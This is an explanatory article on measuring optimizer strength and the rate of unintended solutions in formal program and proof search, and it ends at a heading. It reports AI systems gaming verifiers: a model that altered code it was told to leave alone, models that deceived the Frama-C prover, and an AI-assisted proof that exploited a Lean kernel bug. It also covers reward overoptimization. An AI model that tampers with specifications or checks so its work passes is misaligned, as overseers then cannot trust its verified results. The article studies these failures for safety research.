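# Measuring optimizer strength and the rate of unintended solutions in formal search

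## What does it mean for a formal search to find an unintended solution?

A formal search is an automated search for a program, proof or design that a mechanical checker will accept. Someone writes the condition a solution must meet in a language exact enough for a machine. A search procedure then proposes candidates, and the checker accepts or rejects each one without a human having to read it. Such searches can now be very large. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists among the milestones of 2026 a machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the AI company Anthropic. The proof is 13 million lines long, written in the proof language Lean, and took 11 days to generate.

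Nobody checks 13 million lines by eye, but people can still read the condition at the top. A candidate can meet that condition exactly and still miss its purpose, and no amount of checking removes this difficulty. The question is whether this happens more often as the search gets stronger. Much of the evidence comes from test suites and answer checkers, and rather less from proof checkers, so it matters which kind of checker each result relies on.

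### A contract for sorting

The *specification* is the written, machine-checkable condition, and the *verifier* is the program that accepts or rejects a candidate against it. Some verifiers are proof checkers, which accept a program only with a logical proof that it meets the specification on every possible input. Others are test suites, which run the program on a finite list of inputs and check the results, so the tests are the specification. A verifier can also be a learned scorer, which is a model trained to grade candidates. An *accepted solution* is any candidate the verifier accepts.

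Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the author writes a specification that requires the output to be in increasing order. The example comes from Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it might look like this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
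  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is a postcondition, a property that the output must have when the method finishes. A precondition, which begins with `requires`, restricts the inputs. Here the postcondition is that no element of `b` exceeds a later one. The body between the braces ignores the input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements to compare, so the postcondition holds for every input. The proof is valid, but the program is an *unintended solution*, meaning an accepted solution that does not do what the specification's author wanted.

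The contract can be fixed by adding a clause that the output must be a permutation of the input, that is, the same items in some order. Requiring only that the output be as long as the input would still let a list of zeros pass. The specification that Yang, Li and colleagues wrote by hand for a variant of the sorting task, in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), puts the permutation clause first. This clause is also harder to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes groups of students who had to verify two sorting algorithms with a program verifier. Apart from the groups whose specifications contradicted themselves, every group could prove that the output was sorted, but the permutation property gave them the most trouble. The verifier accepted the contradictory specifications because they constrained the program only on impossible inputs, so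 any program would satisfy them.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines a loose specification precisely. For an input x, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. The specification is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every input that the precondition admits, and weak if A(x) has more than one member for some such input. The paper shows that a specification is weak by giving a second program that Dafny also verifies and an input for which the two programs return different outputs. One example is a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that a climber can reach the top. Its postcondition only requires the answer to be at least zero, so Dafny still accepted the method after Silva, Amaral and colleagues replaced its whole body with one line that returns 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a climber who can manage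 steps of 1, the original method returns 462.

Silva and colleagues found weak specifications in 3,323 of the 3,910 verified Dafny methods they took from two benchmarks, about 85%. This leaves a lot of room for unintended solutions, but it is not a rate of unintended solutions. Weakness is a property of the specification alone, while whether a solution is unintended also depends on what the author wanted. An author who needs any route between two cities may write a weak specification on purpose. A strong specification can also be wrong. Amster and colleagues show one for removing the front element of an array in which an indexing error requires the output to be the array without its last element. Establishing what the author wanted without relying on hindsight requires separate methods.

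### Weak specifications, verifier bugs and tampering

People often describe three different events as "the search gamed the checker". The specification can be too weak, as in the sorting example. The specification can be fine but the verifier has a bug. Or the search can alter the specification or its assumptions and then solve the easier problem.

Weak and mistaken specifications occur in serious systems. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs. One of them, IronFleet, was supposed to execute each client request exactly once. Its code did so, but its specification did not require it. Silva and colleagues recount that the code still verified after a small patch switched off the filter for duplicate requests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives a cryptographic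 example from security software that AI agents wrote and proved in the language Ada/SPARK. An encoding routine packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The prover verified every proof obligation, but ordinary tests with known answers exposed the fault on the larger versions.

In mathematics, the specification is the formal statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake could not lead to an accepted proof, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. But a mistake that made the statement too easy would allow an accepted proof of the wrong thing. The post also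 reports that around 38 of the 290 Lean files accompanying a large OpenAI release of theorems do not state the main theorem of the paper they belong to. OpenAI had not claimed that they did, so these files are less an example of unintended solutions than a warning that readers may infer too much from "checked in Lean".

An unintended solution can also come from a bug in the verifier. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the acceptance to the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each proof. The conjecture was stated correctly, but the kernel skipped a check on certain parameters in type definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything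 follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a reduced version of the exploit. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Tampering can occur even when the specification is tight and the verifier is sound. In an example from an appendix to *DafnyPro* (2026), a language model was supposed to add loop invariants, the facts a verifier needs to reason about a loop, without changing the existing code. The model changed a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`, so any proof it obtained was about a different program. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that similar behavior was common enough to distort scores. They asked models to annotate C programs so that the verification tool Frama-C could prove a given assertion. When they excluded outputs that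 deceived the prover or ignored constraints in the surrounding code, measured accuracy fell by approximately 20%.

A sound proof checker rules out fewer unintended solutions than its reputation suggests, but it is still valuable because it excludes programs that work only on the inputs someone thought to try. For example, a program that stores the expected answers to a test suite in a table passes the suite but fails the proof. In the sorting example, however, the proof lets through a program that returns the empty list, which a single test with the input [3, 1, 2] would catch.

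A proof checker cannot guard against tampering on its own. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool, comparator, that holds a trusted copy of the theorem statement and confirms that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels, which makes a bug in one of them much less likely to let a false proof through. The Collatz exploit did get past a second kernel, but that kernel was an outdated version with a separate bug. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one of them comes with a proof of its consistency. None of these measures protects against a weak specification. The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the trusted statement among the risks that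 remain after every check, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) concludes that nobody can prove a specification adequate. It is hard to see how anyone could, since the author's purpose is not a formal object.

The three events are harder to separate when the search writes the specification as well as the solution. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, warn that an AI system that translates a mathematical text into Lean can change its meaning and still produce code that compiles. Such a change could be classed as either a weak specification or tampering. For measurement, it is practical to finalize and lock the specification before the search begins, and to treat any later change to it as tampering. The three events may well respond differently to a stronger search, and locking the file prevents tampering however strong the search is.

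### Kinds of search

Program synthesis looks for a program, often within a restricted grammar, that satisfies a logical formula or a set of input-output examples. Proof search looks for a chain of inferences that a proof checker accepts as proof of a fixed statement, so an unintended solution nearly always means that the statement or the checker was wrong. Automated program repair edits a faulty program until it passes the verifier, usually a test suite. Language models now do all three. One can sample many candidates from a model and keep those that pass, or train the model against the verifier, rewarding it when a candidate passes so that later candidates pass more often.

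The usual score for such systems is *pass@k*, the share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled candidates is accepted. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where the verifier was a set of unit tests. Draw n candidates for a task, with n at least k, and let c be the number that pass. The estimate for the task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

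where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k candidates, picked from the pool without replacement, all fail. With 10 candidates of which 2 pass, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 0.67 here, and on average it comes out too low.

Pass@k measures acceptance and nothing else. A program that returns the empty list raises it just as much as a program that sorts.

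### The dose-response question

Pharmacologists test a drug by varying the dose, keeping everything else the same and recording the response, and a formal search can be tested the same way. The dose is *optimizer strength*, or how hard the search optimizes for acceptance. It can be raised with more samples, more computation, a larger space of candidates, longer training or a bigger model, though putting these on one scale is a separate problem. The response is the *unintended share*, which is the fraction of tasks with an accepted solution for which the returned solution is unintended. A *dose-response curve* plots the unintended share against optimizer strength, with the tasks, specifications, verifier and labelling method held fixed.

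The rate of unintended solutions has to be a share of accepted solutions, because a stronger search finds more intended and unintended solutions alike. If a weak search returns accepted solutions for 20 tasks out of 100, 2 of them unintended, and a strong one returns them for 80, 8 of them unintended, the number of unintended solutions quadruples but the share stays at 10%.

Whether stronger searches find a larger share of unintended solutions matters for guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes this family of proposals, in which a verifier certifies that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical model of the world. They acknowledge that the specification may need to be highly accurate when the system optimizes strongly. If the share of unintended solutions rises with optimizer strength, a specification's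 success under a weak search is poor evidence that it will be safe under a strong one.

One might expect the rate of unintended solutions to rise with optimizer strength, because some of the candidates that a specification allows are contrived and a weak search never reaches them. The Collatz exploit needed unrelated flaws in two kernels. De Moura reports that one of Lean's developers suggested it surfaced when it did because models strong enough to find such a bug had become available. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) provides some older support. It rescored language models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, after adding 80 times as many tests. Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%, and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. One would expect the larger drop at 100 samples if extra sampling produces disproportionately many wrong programs that pass inadequate tests. But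 these are the worst drops among many models, possibly from different models, so they do not establish how the drop changes with the number of samples.

The opposing expectation is that a stronger search finds the intended solution more often, because loopholes are often simpler than intended solutions. Returning the empty list takes one line, far less than a sorting algorithm, so a weak search that tries short programs first will find the loophole and stop. Finding a real sort takes a stronger search. A capable language model can also infer from the task description that the author wants the items kept, and write a proper sort even though the contract does not require one.

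Both arguments depend on whether the loophole or the intended solution is harder to reach, which differs from task to task. It also matters whether the search stops at the first accepted candidate or continues, and if it continues, what rule it uses to choose. The extreme case is a task with no intended solution. If the Collatz conjecture is true, every accepted disproof of it is unintended. A search strong enough to produce one would increase its share of unintended solutions, while a weaker search would find nothing on the same task.

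## How can the strength of an optimizer be expressed as a number?

A dose-response curve needs a number on its horizontal axis, but samples, computation, training and model size all come in different units. Optimizer strength can be measured by how unlikely the search's result would be without any search, or by adding up what went into the search. The first measure applies to any method but requires choosing a baseline, while inputs are easier to count but harder to compare.

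### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring an optimizer's achievement in bits. All possible outcomes are ranked by preference, and the score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction that are at least as good as the one the process reached. If a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes, two outcomes are at least that good (the best one and itself), so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. Reaching the best of eight scores 3 bits. Each extra bit means half as many outcomes are at least as good, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits.

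The calculation needs a preference order and a way of weighing outcomes. In a formal search, the natural preference order is the verifier's, which usually has only two ranks, accepted and rejected. If r is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate drawn from the baseline, every accepted candidate scores −log₂ r and every rejected one scores zero. The sorting program that returns the empty list therefore scores the same as a real sort. This is necessary because optimizer strength has to be measured independently of whether the solutions are intended. If the ranking followed the author's wishes instead, an unintended solution would count as weak optimization by definition.

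Choosing the baseline is a bigger problem, because the number depends on it. Suppose the verifier would accept one in a trillion random strings of Dafny symbols, but half of the programs that a certain language model writes. The same accepted program then represents 40 bits of optimization relative to random strings and 1 bit relative to the model, and both figures are correct. Yudkowsky noticed that people choose a baseline without realizing it. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard.

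*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several ways to improve on this measure, makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution over outcomes, which describes what would happen if nobody acted. It scores an outcome by the default probability of doing at least that well, so a score of two bits means that probability was one in four. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its possible results. One commenter objected that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem", because it amounts to knowing in advance which tasks are hard.

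The post also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out. One proposal weights each outcome by its value above the worst outcome. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits, because it supplies two thirds of the default expected value. Adding a fourth outcome that is worth −1000 and has no chance of happening raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits. (The post says this kind of distortion lowers the score, but in this example its formula raises it.) Another proposal, from Wentworth, converts values into probabilities, but doubling all the values then doubles the number of bits. The post ends without finding a good measure. A formal search with a yes/no verifier doesn't need these refinements, because it has no finer grades of preference to weigh, but it still needs a default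 distribution.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post also objected that the measure does not account for the number of trials. A search that succeeds on its first try gets the same score as one that reaches the same result after a million failures. One reader distinguished power, which an observer sees in the results, from effort, which depends on the particular search procedure. An experimenter who wants to apply more optimization can only increase the effort, so a formula relating effort to power would help.

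### Best-of-n in nats

For language models such a formula exists, at least for repeated sampling. The natural baseline is the model itself, before any selection or further training. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes candidate y in one attempt, and q(y) the probability that the whole search returns y. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

the average, over what the search returns, of the log of how much more likely the search has made it. It is zero if the search changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

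OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses this KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization. In one case it gives, a search returns the first sample that falls in some set, and the divergence is the negative log of that set's probability. If the set consists of the accepted candidates, the divergence is log(1/r), which is Yudkowsky's score converted to nats.

Best-of-n means drawing n candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. To find its KL divergence, assume that no two candidates share a score and that no single candidate is at all likely. Replace each score with its percentile u, the fraction of the model's candidates that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Therefore

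KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the last integral equals −1/n. This comes to 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.93 for n = 1024. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed up to 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats in an experiment with a learned scorer.

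*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had used it as if it were exact. The formula assumes that every candidate has negligible probability. A language model produces discrete texts, so each text occupies an interval of the percentile scale rather than a point. Selection pushes draws toward the top of each interval, and the formula counts this movement even though every draw within an interval gives the same text.

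Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, as n grows. But the formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10, and its value keeps growing without limit. With L equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off when n is around L.

The formula's error depends on the length of the candidates. Beirami and colleagues showed that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. If no program has a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats at n = 1000. For a question with a short answer, such as the capital of France, they found the formula loose at about 20 samples. More recent theoretical papers, such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) and *The Asymptotics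 of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), use the formula as a bound.

### What a yes/no verifier changes

Beirami and colleagues assumed in their analysis of best-of-n that every candidate has a different score. This is nearly true with a learned scorer, but not with a proof checker or a test suite that a program must pass in full, since all accepted candidates tie and so do all rejected ones. The formula can then be badly wrong, even when the candidates are long programs that are each very improbable.

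The correct figure is easy to work out. Suppose the verifier accepts a single candidate with probability r. The search draws n candidates and returns the first accepted one, or a rejected one if they all fail. It succeeds with probability A = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Because the search has no preference among accepted candidates, their probabilities relative to each other remain what they were in the model, and the same goes for the rejected ones. The only thing that moves is the total probability of acceptance, from r to A, so

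KL = A log(A/r) + (1 − A) log( (1 − A)/(1 − r) ).

For r = 0.01 and n = 100, A is about 0.63 and the two terms are 2.63 and −0.36. Their sum shows that the output has moved by 2.27 nats, while the best-of-n formula gives 3.62. The expected version of Yudkowsky's measure, A log(1/r), gives 2.92 nats, so a report should name the quantity as well as the unit.

As n grows, A approaches 1 and the divergence approaches its upper bound, log(1/r). For r = 0.01, this bound is 4.61 nats. Once a search succeeds nearly every time, further samples add almost nothing, because a yes/no verifier does not rank the candidates it accepts. The two-output example of Beirami and colleagues is the case r = 1/2.

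| Samples drawn | Best-of-n formula | r = 0.5 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 2.27 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Limit | none | 0.69 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

The same n therefore gives a different dose on each task. On the easy task, the dose stops growing before n reaches 10. On the hardest task, it is still small at 1,000 samples because the search usually fails and returns an ordinary rejected candidate. For the same reason, a benchmark's dose should not be computed from its average acceptance rate. If half the tasks have r = 0.5 and half have r = 0.0001, the average dose at n = 100 is 0.36 nats, but putting the average acceptance rate of 0.25 into the equation gives 1.39 nats.

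Among the runs that succeed, the divergence is log(1/r) for any n. On a single task, extra samples make the search succeed more often but don't change the mix of accepted candidates it returns. Any explanation of how the share of unintended solutions changes with sampling has to start from this fact.

Many searches have no fixed n and draw until the verifier accepts something. Beirami and colleagues also analyze this procedure, which they call rewind-and-repeat. The divergence is exactly log(1/r), and the search needs 1/r draws on average. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence that doesn't require knowing r. For example, a success on the fourth draw gives 1.83 nats. The estimate from a single run is noisy, but the average over many runs converges to the true divergence. The task alone determines the divergence unless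 the experimenter caps the number of draws.

Small changes to the selection rule alter these numbers. If the search collects all the accepted candidates and keeps the shortest, or lets a learned scorer choose among them, the ties disappear and the divergence can keep growing with n, past the limit of log(1/r). A test suite that reports the fraction of tests passed falls between pass/fail checking and a ranking without ties, with as many ranks as there are possible scores. The way n is chosen also affects the divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes best-of-Poisson, in which the number of samples is itself random. For an average of 16 draws, the paper's formula gives a divergence of 1.78 nats, compared with 1.84 for exactly 16.

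### Where a common scale breaks down

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one optimization method but should not be used to compare different methods. Using learned scorers, they compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same improvement. It also used far more to reach the same amount of overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true objective gets worse.

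They explain that training may change a model in ways unrelated to the score, such as altering its style or narrowing its vocabulary, which adds to the divergence without adding to the optimization. A tiny change in the right place can add to the optimization while barely adding to the divergence. OpenAI likewise remarks that "not all nats are equal".

Yes/no verifiers widen the gap between the two methods. Suppose a model starts with r = 0.01, and training narrows it until it always writes one accepted program that it originally wrote once in a million attempts. Training has then moved its output by log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Sampling from the original model can move the output by at most 4.61 nats, even though the verifier accepts nearly all of the resulting programs, compared with all of the trained model's.

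Gao and colleagues suggest the learned score as an alternative measure, and on that scale the two methods looked much more alike. The equivalent for a yes/no verifier is the acceptance rate, so one could compare a sampling search and a trained model at settings where each solves 60% of the tasks. This seems a sensible check alongside KL divergence, although it cannot distinguish between searches that both solve nearly every task.

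A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small problem either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers learned rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to neglect. It proves that, even with a penalty on KL divergence, some models can obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. KL divergence measures how much optimization has been applied, but the harm per nat depends on the verifier.

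### Counting what goes in

Most experiments report an input instead. The number of samples, n, is the easiest input to control because changing it doesn't change the model. Every candidate comes from the same distribution, and n only sets how many go to the verifier. The chance that a search returns a given candidate is therefore at most n times the chance of drawing it once. If a model writes some contrived program once in a million attempts, a search with 100 samples has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning it. This limit doesn't apply to training, which changes the distribution itself.

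The number of samples doesn't measure how much work goes into each one. A hundred one-line guesses and a hundred programs that each follow pages of reasoning both count as n = 100. In OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. A larger n therefore brought in more information as well as more answers to choose from.

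Counting tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, puts long and short attempts on one scale. Arithmetic operations are a better unit for comparing models, since a large model uses more of them per token than a small one. But both units measure the amount of computation, and the effect of that computation depends on how the search uses it. OpenAI reports that best-of-n moves the output more efficiently than reinforcement learning when the required divergence is small, but needs more computation when the divergence is large. A hundred independent attempts and one attempt a hundred times as long may use the same amount of computation and find quite different programs.

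Search depth, or the number of steps, describes searches that build on their earlier work. A proof search extends a partial proof one inference at a time, and a repair loop sends the verifier's error message back to the model for another try. Each round of repair starts from the last failure and has its own acceptance rate, so the equation with a single r, which treats attempts as samples, does not apply. Depth also limits which solutions a search can find. A limit of five inferences excludes every proof that needs six, however many five-step proofs the search tries. Studies often set a time limit instead, which makes the amount of search depend on the speed of the computer. If the same limit covers the verifier, raising it can also change which candidates pass, because an automated prover may run out of time on a correct program.

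In classical program synthesis, the obvious setting to vary is the size of the search space, usually the number of programs a grammar can produce. Suppose a space contains about a million programs (2²⁰) and the verifier accepts one of them. Finding it scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure if all programs count equally. If the grammar is enlarged to 2³⁰ programs and none of the new ones are acceptable, the score rises to 30 bits, but a search that tries the old programs first does no more work than before. If the larger grammar instead produces 1,024 equivalent versions of each old program, the space also contains 2³⁰ programs, but the score stays at 20 bits. Interpreting the size of a space therefore requires knowing the proportion of acceptable programs in it and the order in which the search tries them. Unlike other settings, a larger grammar can also make possible a solution that no amount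 of searching the smaller one would find, so experiments on search spaces need separate analysis.

The number of training steps is the number of times an algorithm has adjusted the model. Each step starts from the model left by the previous one, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty to limit these changes, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. Ten times as many steps would therefore mean about a hundred times the divergence, while ten times as many samples adds at most 2.3 nats. A step is also not a standard unit, because the number of candidates scored before each adjustment and the size of the adjustment can vary.

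### Model scale

Model size is the hardest input to interpret. KL divergence does not capture it, because each model serves as its own baseline, so a single sample counts as zero nats however capable the model is. Gao and colleagues optimized models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against learned scorers. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, even though the larger model performed better overall. A study that varies both model and sample count therefore needs a separate axis for each.

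Parameter counts and training computation used to indicate a model's ability fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, made up 90–99% of training computation when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, including training on the outputs of other models and further training in reasoning, so two models of the same size can differ greatly in strength.

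Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by perplexity, or equivalently pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This omission is especially serious for a study of formal search, because reinforcement learning is the stage at which developers may reward a model directly for passing tests.

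Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Losses measured on another company's data could not be compared directly with these. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a developer could game the measure, since it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and would therefore predict ordinary text badly.

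The remaining option is to score models by what they can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) statistically combines many benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, even when the models were tested on different ones. It makes no assumption about how ability depends on computation. The resulting score is probably the best single number for model scale. However, if some benchmarks accept unintended solutions, a model that finds many of them will get a higher strength score, so a correlation between strength and unintended solutions would be partly built in. Researchers can reduce this problem by excluding from the score any benchmark that resembles the tasks under study.

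### What to report

No single number covers all of this, so a study has to describe the optimization it applied in enough detail for others to reproduce it. A sampling experiment should at least report the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings (including temperature, which controls how varied the candidates are), the number of samples and the length limit for each. It is just as important to state whether the search returns the first accepted candidate or compares several, how it breaks ties, and what it returns when every candidate fails. If the search builds on earlier attempts, the study should also report the step limit and describe any feedback from the verifier. A synthesis experiment should publish the grammar and the order of enumeration. For training, the useful details are the number of steps, the number of candidates scored per step, the reward, and the KL divergence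 from the starting model. Every study should also report the verifier's version and time limit.

The most valuable addition would be the acceptance rate r for each task, estimated from a large pool of single draws at the baseline settings. Benchmarks that report pass@k already have the data, since r can be estimated as c/N when c of N draws are accepted. With r and n, a reader can compute the divergence for each task and check whether a tenfold increase in samples raised it a lot or hardly at all.

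If none of 1,000 candidates drawn for a task is accepted, r could be zero, and one can conclude with 95% confidence only that it is below about 0.003. The limit, log(1/r), is then at least 5.8 nats, with no upper bound. A study should report such tasks with that lower bound instead of dropping them, because a stronger search may find their first accepted solution.

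## How can a solution be labelled unintended without hindsight?

Calculating the unintended share, the vertical axis of a dose-response curve, requires deciding which accepted solutions are unintended. But people often work out exactly what they wanted only when they see a solution they dislike. Suppose a search returns a sorting program that puts the items in order but drops duplicates. An author who had never thought about duplicates may now feel that the program was obviously supposed to keep them, though the question would not have come up if the search had returned an ordinary sort.

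A label assigned with hindsight depends partly on how surprising the solution is. A stronger search may well return stranger solutions, and people examine strange solutions more closely, so the unintended share could appear to rise only because of the extra scrutiny. Researchers can avoid this by defining what counts as unintended before anyone sees the results.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing how something turned out makes it seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the original experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar historical event or a psychotherapy case, followed by four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then estimated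 how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

Learning an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result gave the Gurkhas a 21.3% chance of victory, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won put it at 38.4%. The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after severe setbacks at 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

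Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the effect was still 9.2 points. When another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, the effect was 8.7 points.

Later attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two that failed. None of this research involved judging programs or proofs, so the size of hindsight bias in labelling solutions is unknown. But if it resembles what Fischhoff found, asking people to disregard a surprising solution will not help much, and it is safer to have them write down their requirements before they see it.

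### A lemma that was too easy

Even when the intention is on record, someone has to compare it with the solution. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives an example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, from a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results in Lean. The project needed a proof of an inequality, and the AI system AlphaProof very quickly found one that Lean's proof checker accepted. But the formal statement used division of natural numbers, which rounds down, where its writers had meant ordinary division. Lean therefore evaluated 3/2 as 1, which turned the term n^(3/2) into n.

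An AI coding assistant had translated the statement from an informal version, and Tao took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough. The informal version existed before the proof, so the proof can be labelled unintended without hindsight. The mistake could still be missed at first, because, as Tao points out, a human might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy to prove, but an automated tool may not flag this. He expected the project to discover the error eventually, when someone tried to use the lemma.

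Counting only the mistakes that people happen to notice would miss those in lemmas that nobody goes on to use. A suspiciously easy proof also becomes a weaker clue as provers improve, because they prove the intended lemmas quickly too. A study therefore needs to check every accepted solution, or a random sample, in the same way. Static checkers can do a small part of this checking by scanning Lean statements for known pitfalls.

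### Withheld tests

The simplest way to fix the label in advance is to withhold some tests from the search. The search optimizes against one test suite, and the experimenter runs each accepted program on another. A program that passes the first suite but fails the second counts as unintended, however reasonable it looks. Researchers often generate the withheld tests automatically from a trusted reference program.

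These tests can miss most of the wrong programs. Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On reliability of patch correctness assessment*, studied 189 patches, or small code changes, that eight automated repair tools had produced for faulty Java programs, with each program's test suite as the verifier. A panel of professional developers judged 152 of the patches incorrect. Two test-generation tools exposed 27 and 31 of these, and together they exposed 51, about a third, despite producing more than a thousand tests per method. However, the panel agreed that every patch the tools exposed was incorrect.

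Withheld tests appear to perform much better when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for Rust programs, making one condition in each slightly stronger or weaker than it should be. The proof checker Verus had accepted all 943 altered contracts, and the researchers' test cases detected 771 of them, or 82%. Among contracts with a weakened postcondition, the tests caught 90% of those with a loosened comparison, such as ≥ in place of >, but only 73% of those with a missing clause, such as the sorting contract that allows an empty list.

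The two studies use different programming languages and test different things, which may explain part of the gap between 82% and a third. Planted errors also may not resemble those a search finds, and *VerusEval* warns against treating its detection rates as estimates for naturally occurring defects.

Withheld tests also inherit the faults of the reference program. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, 2019) generated random tests from human-written fixes and ran them on 638 patches. The tests showed that 10 patches were wrong, although the researchers who produced them had classified them as correct. The study also found that the human fix is an imperfect standard. If the task leaves a choice open, a program can differ from the reference and still do what the task's author wanted.

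### Reference specifications

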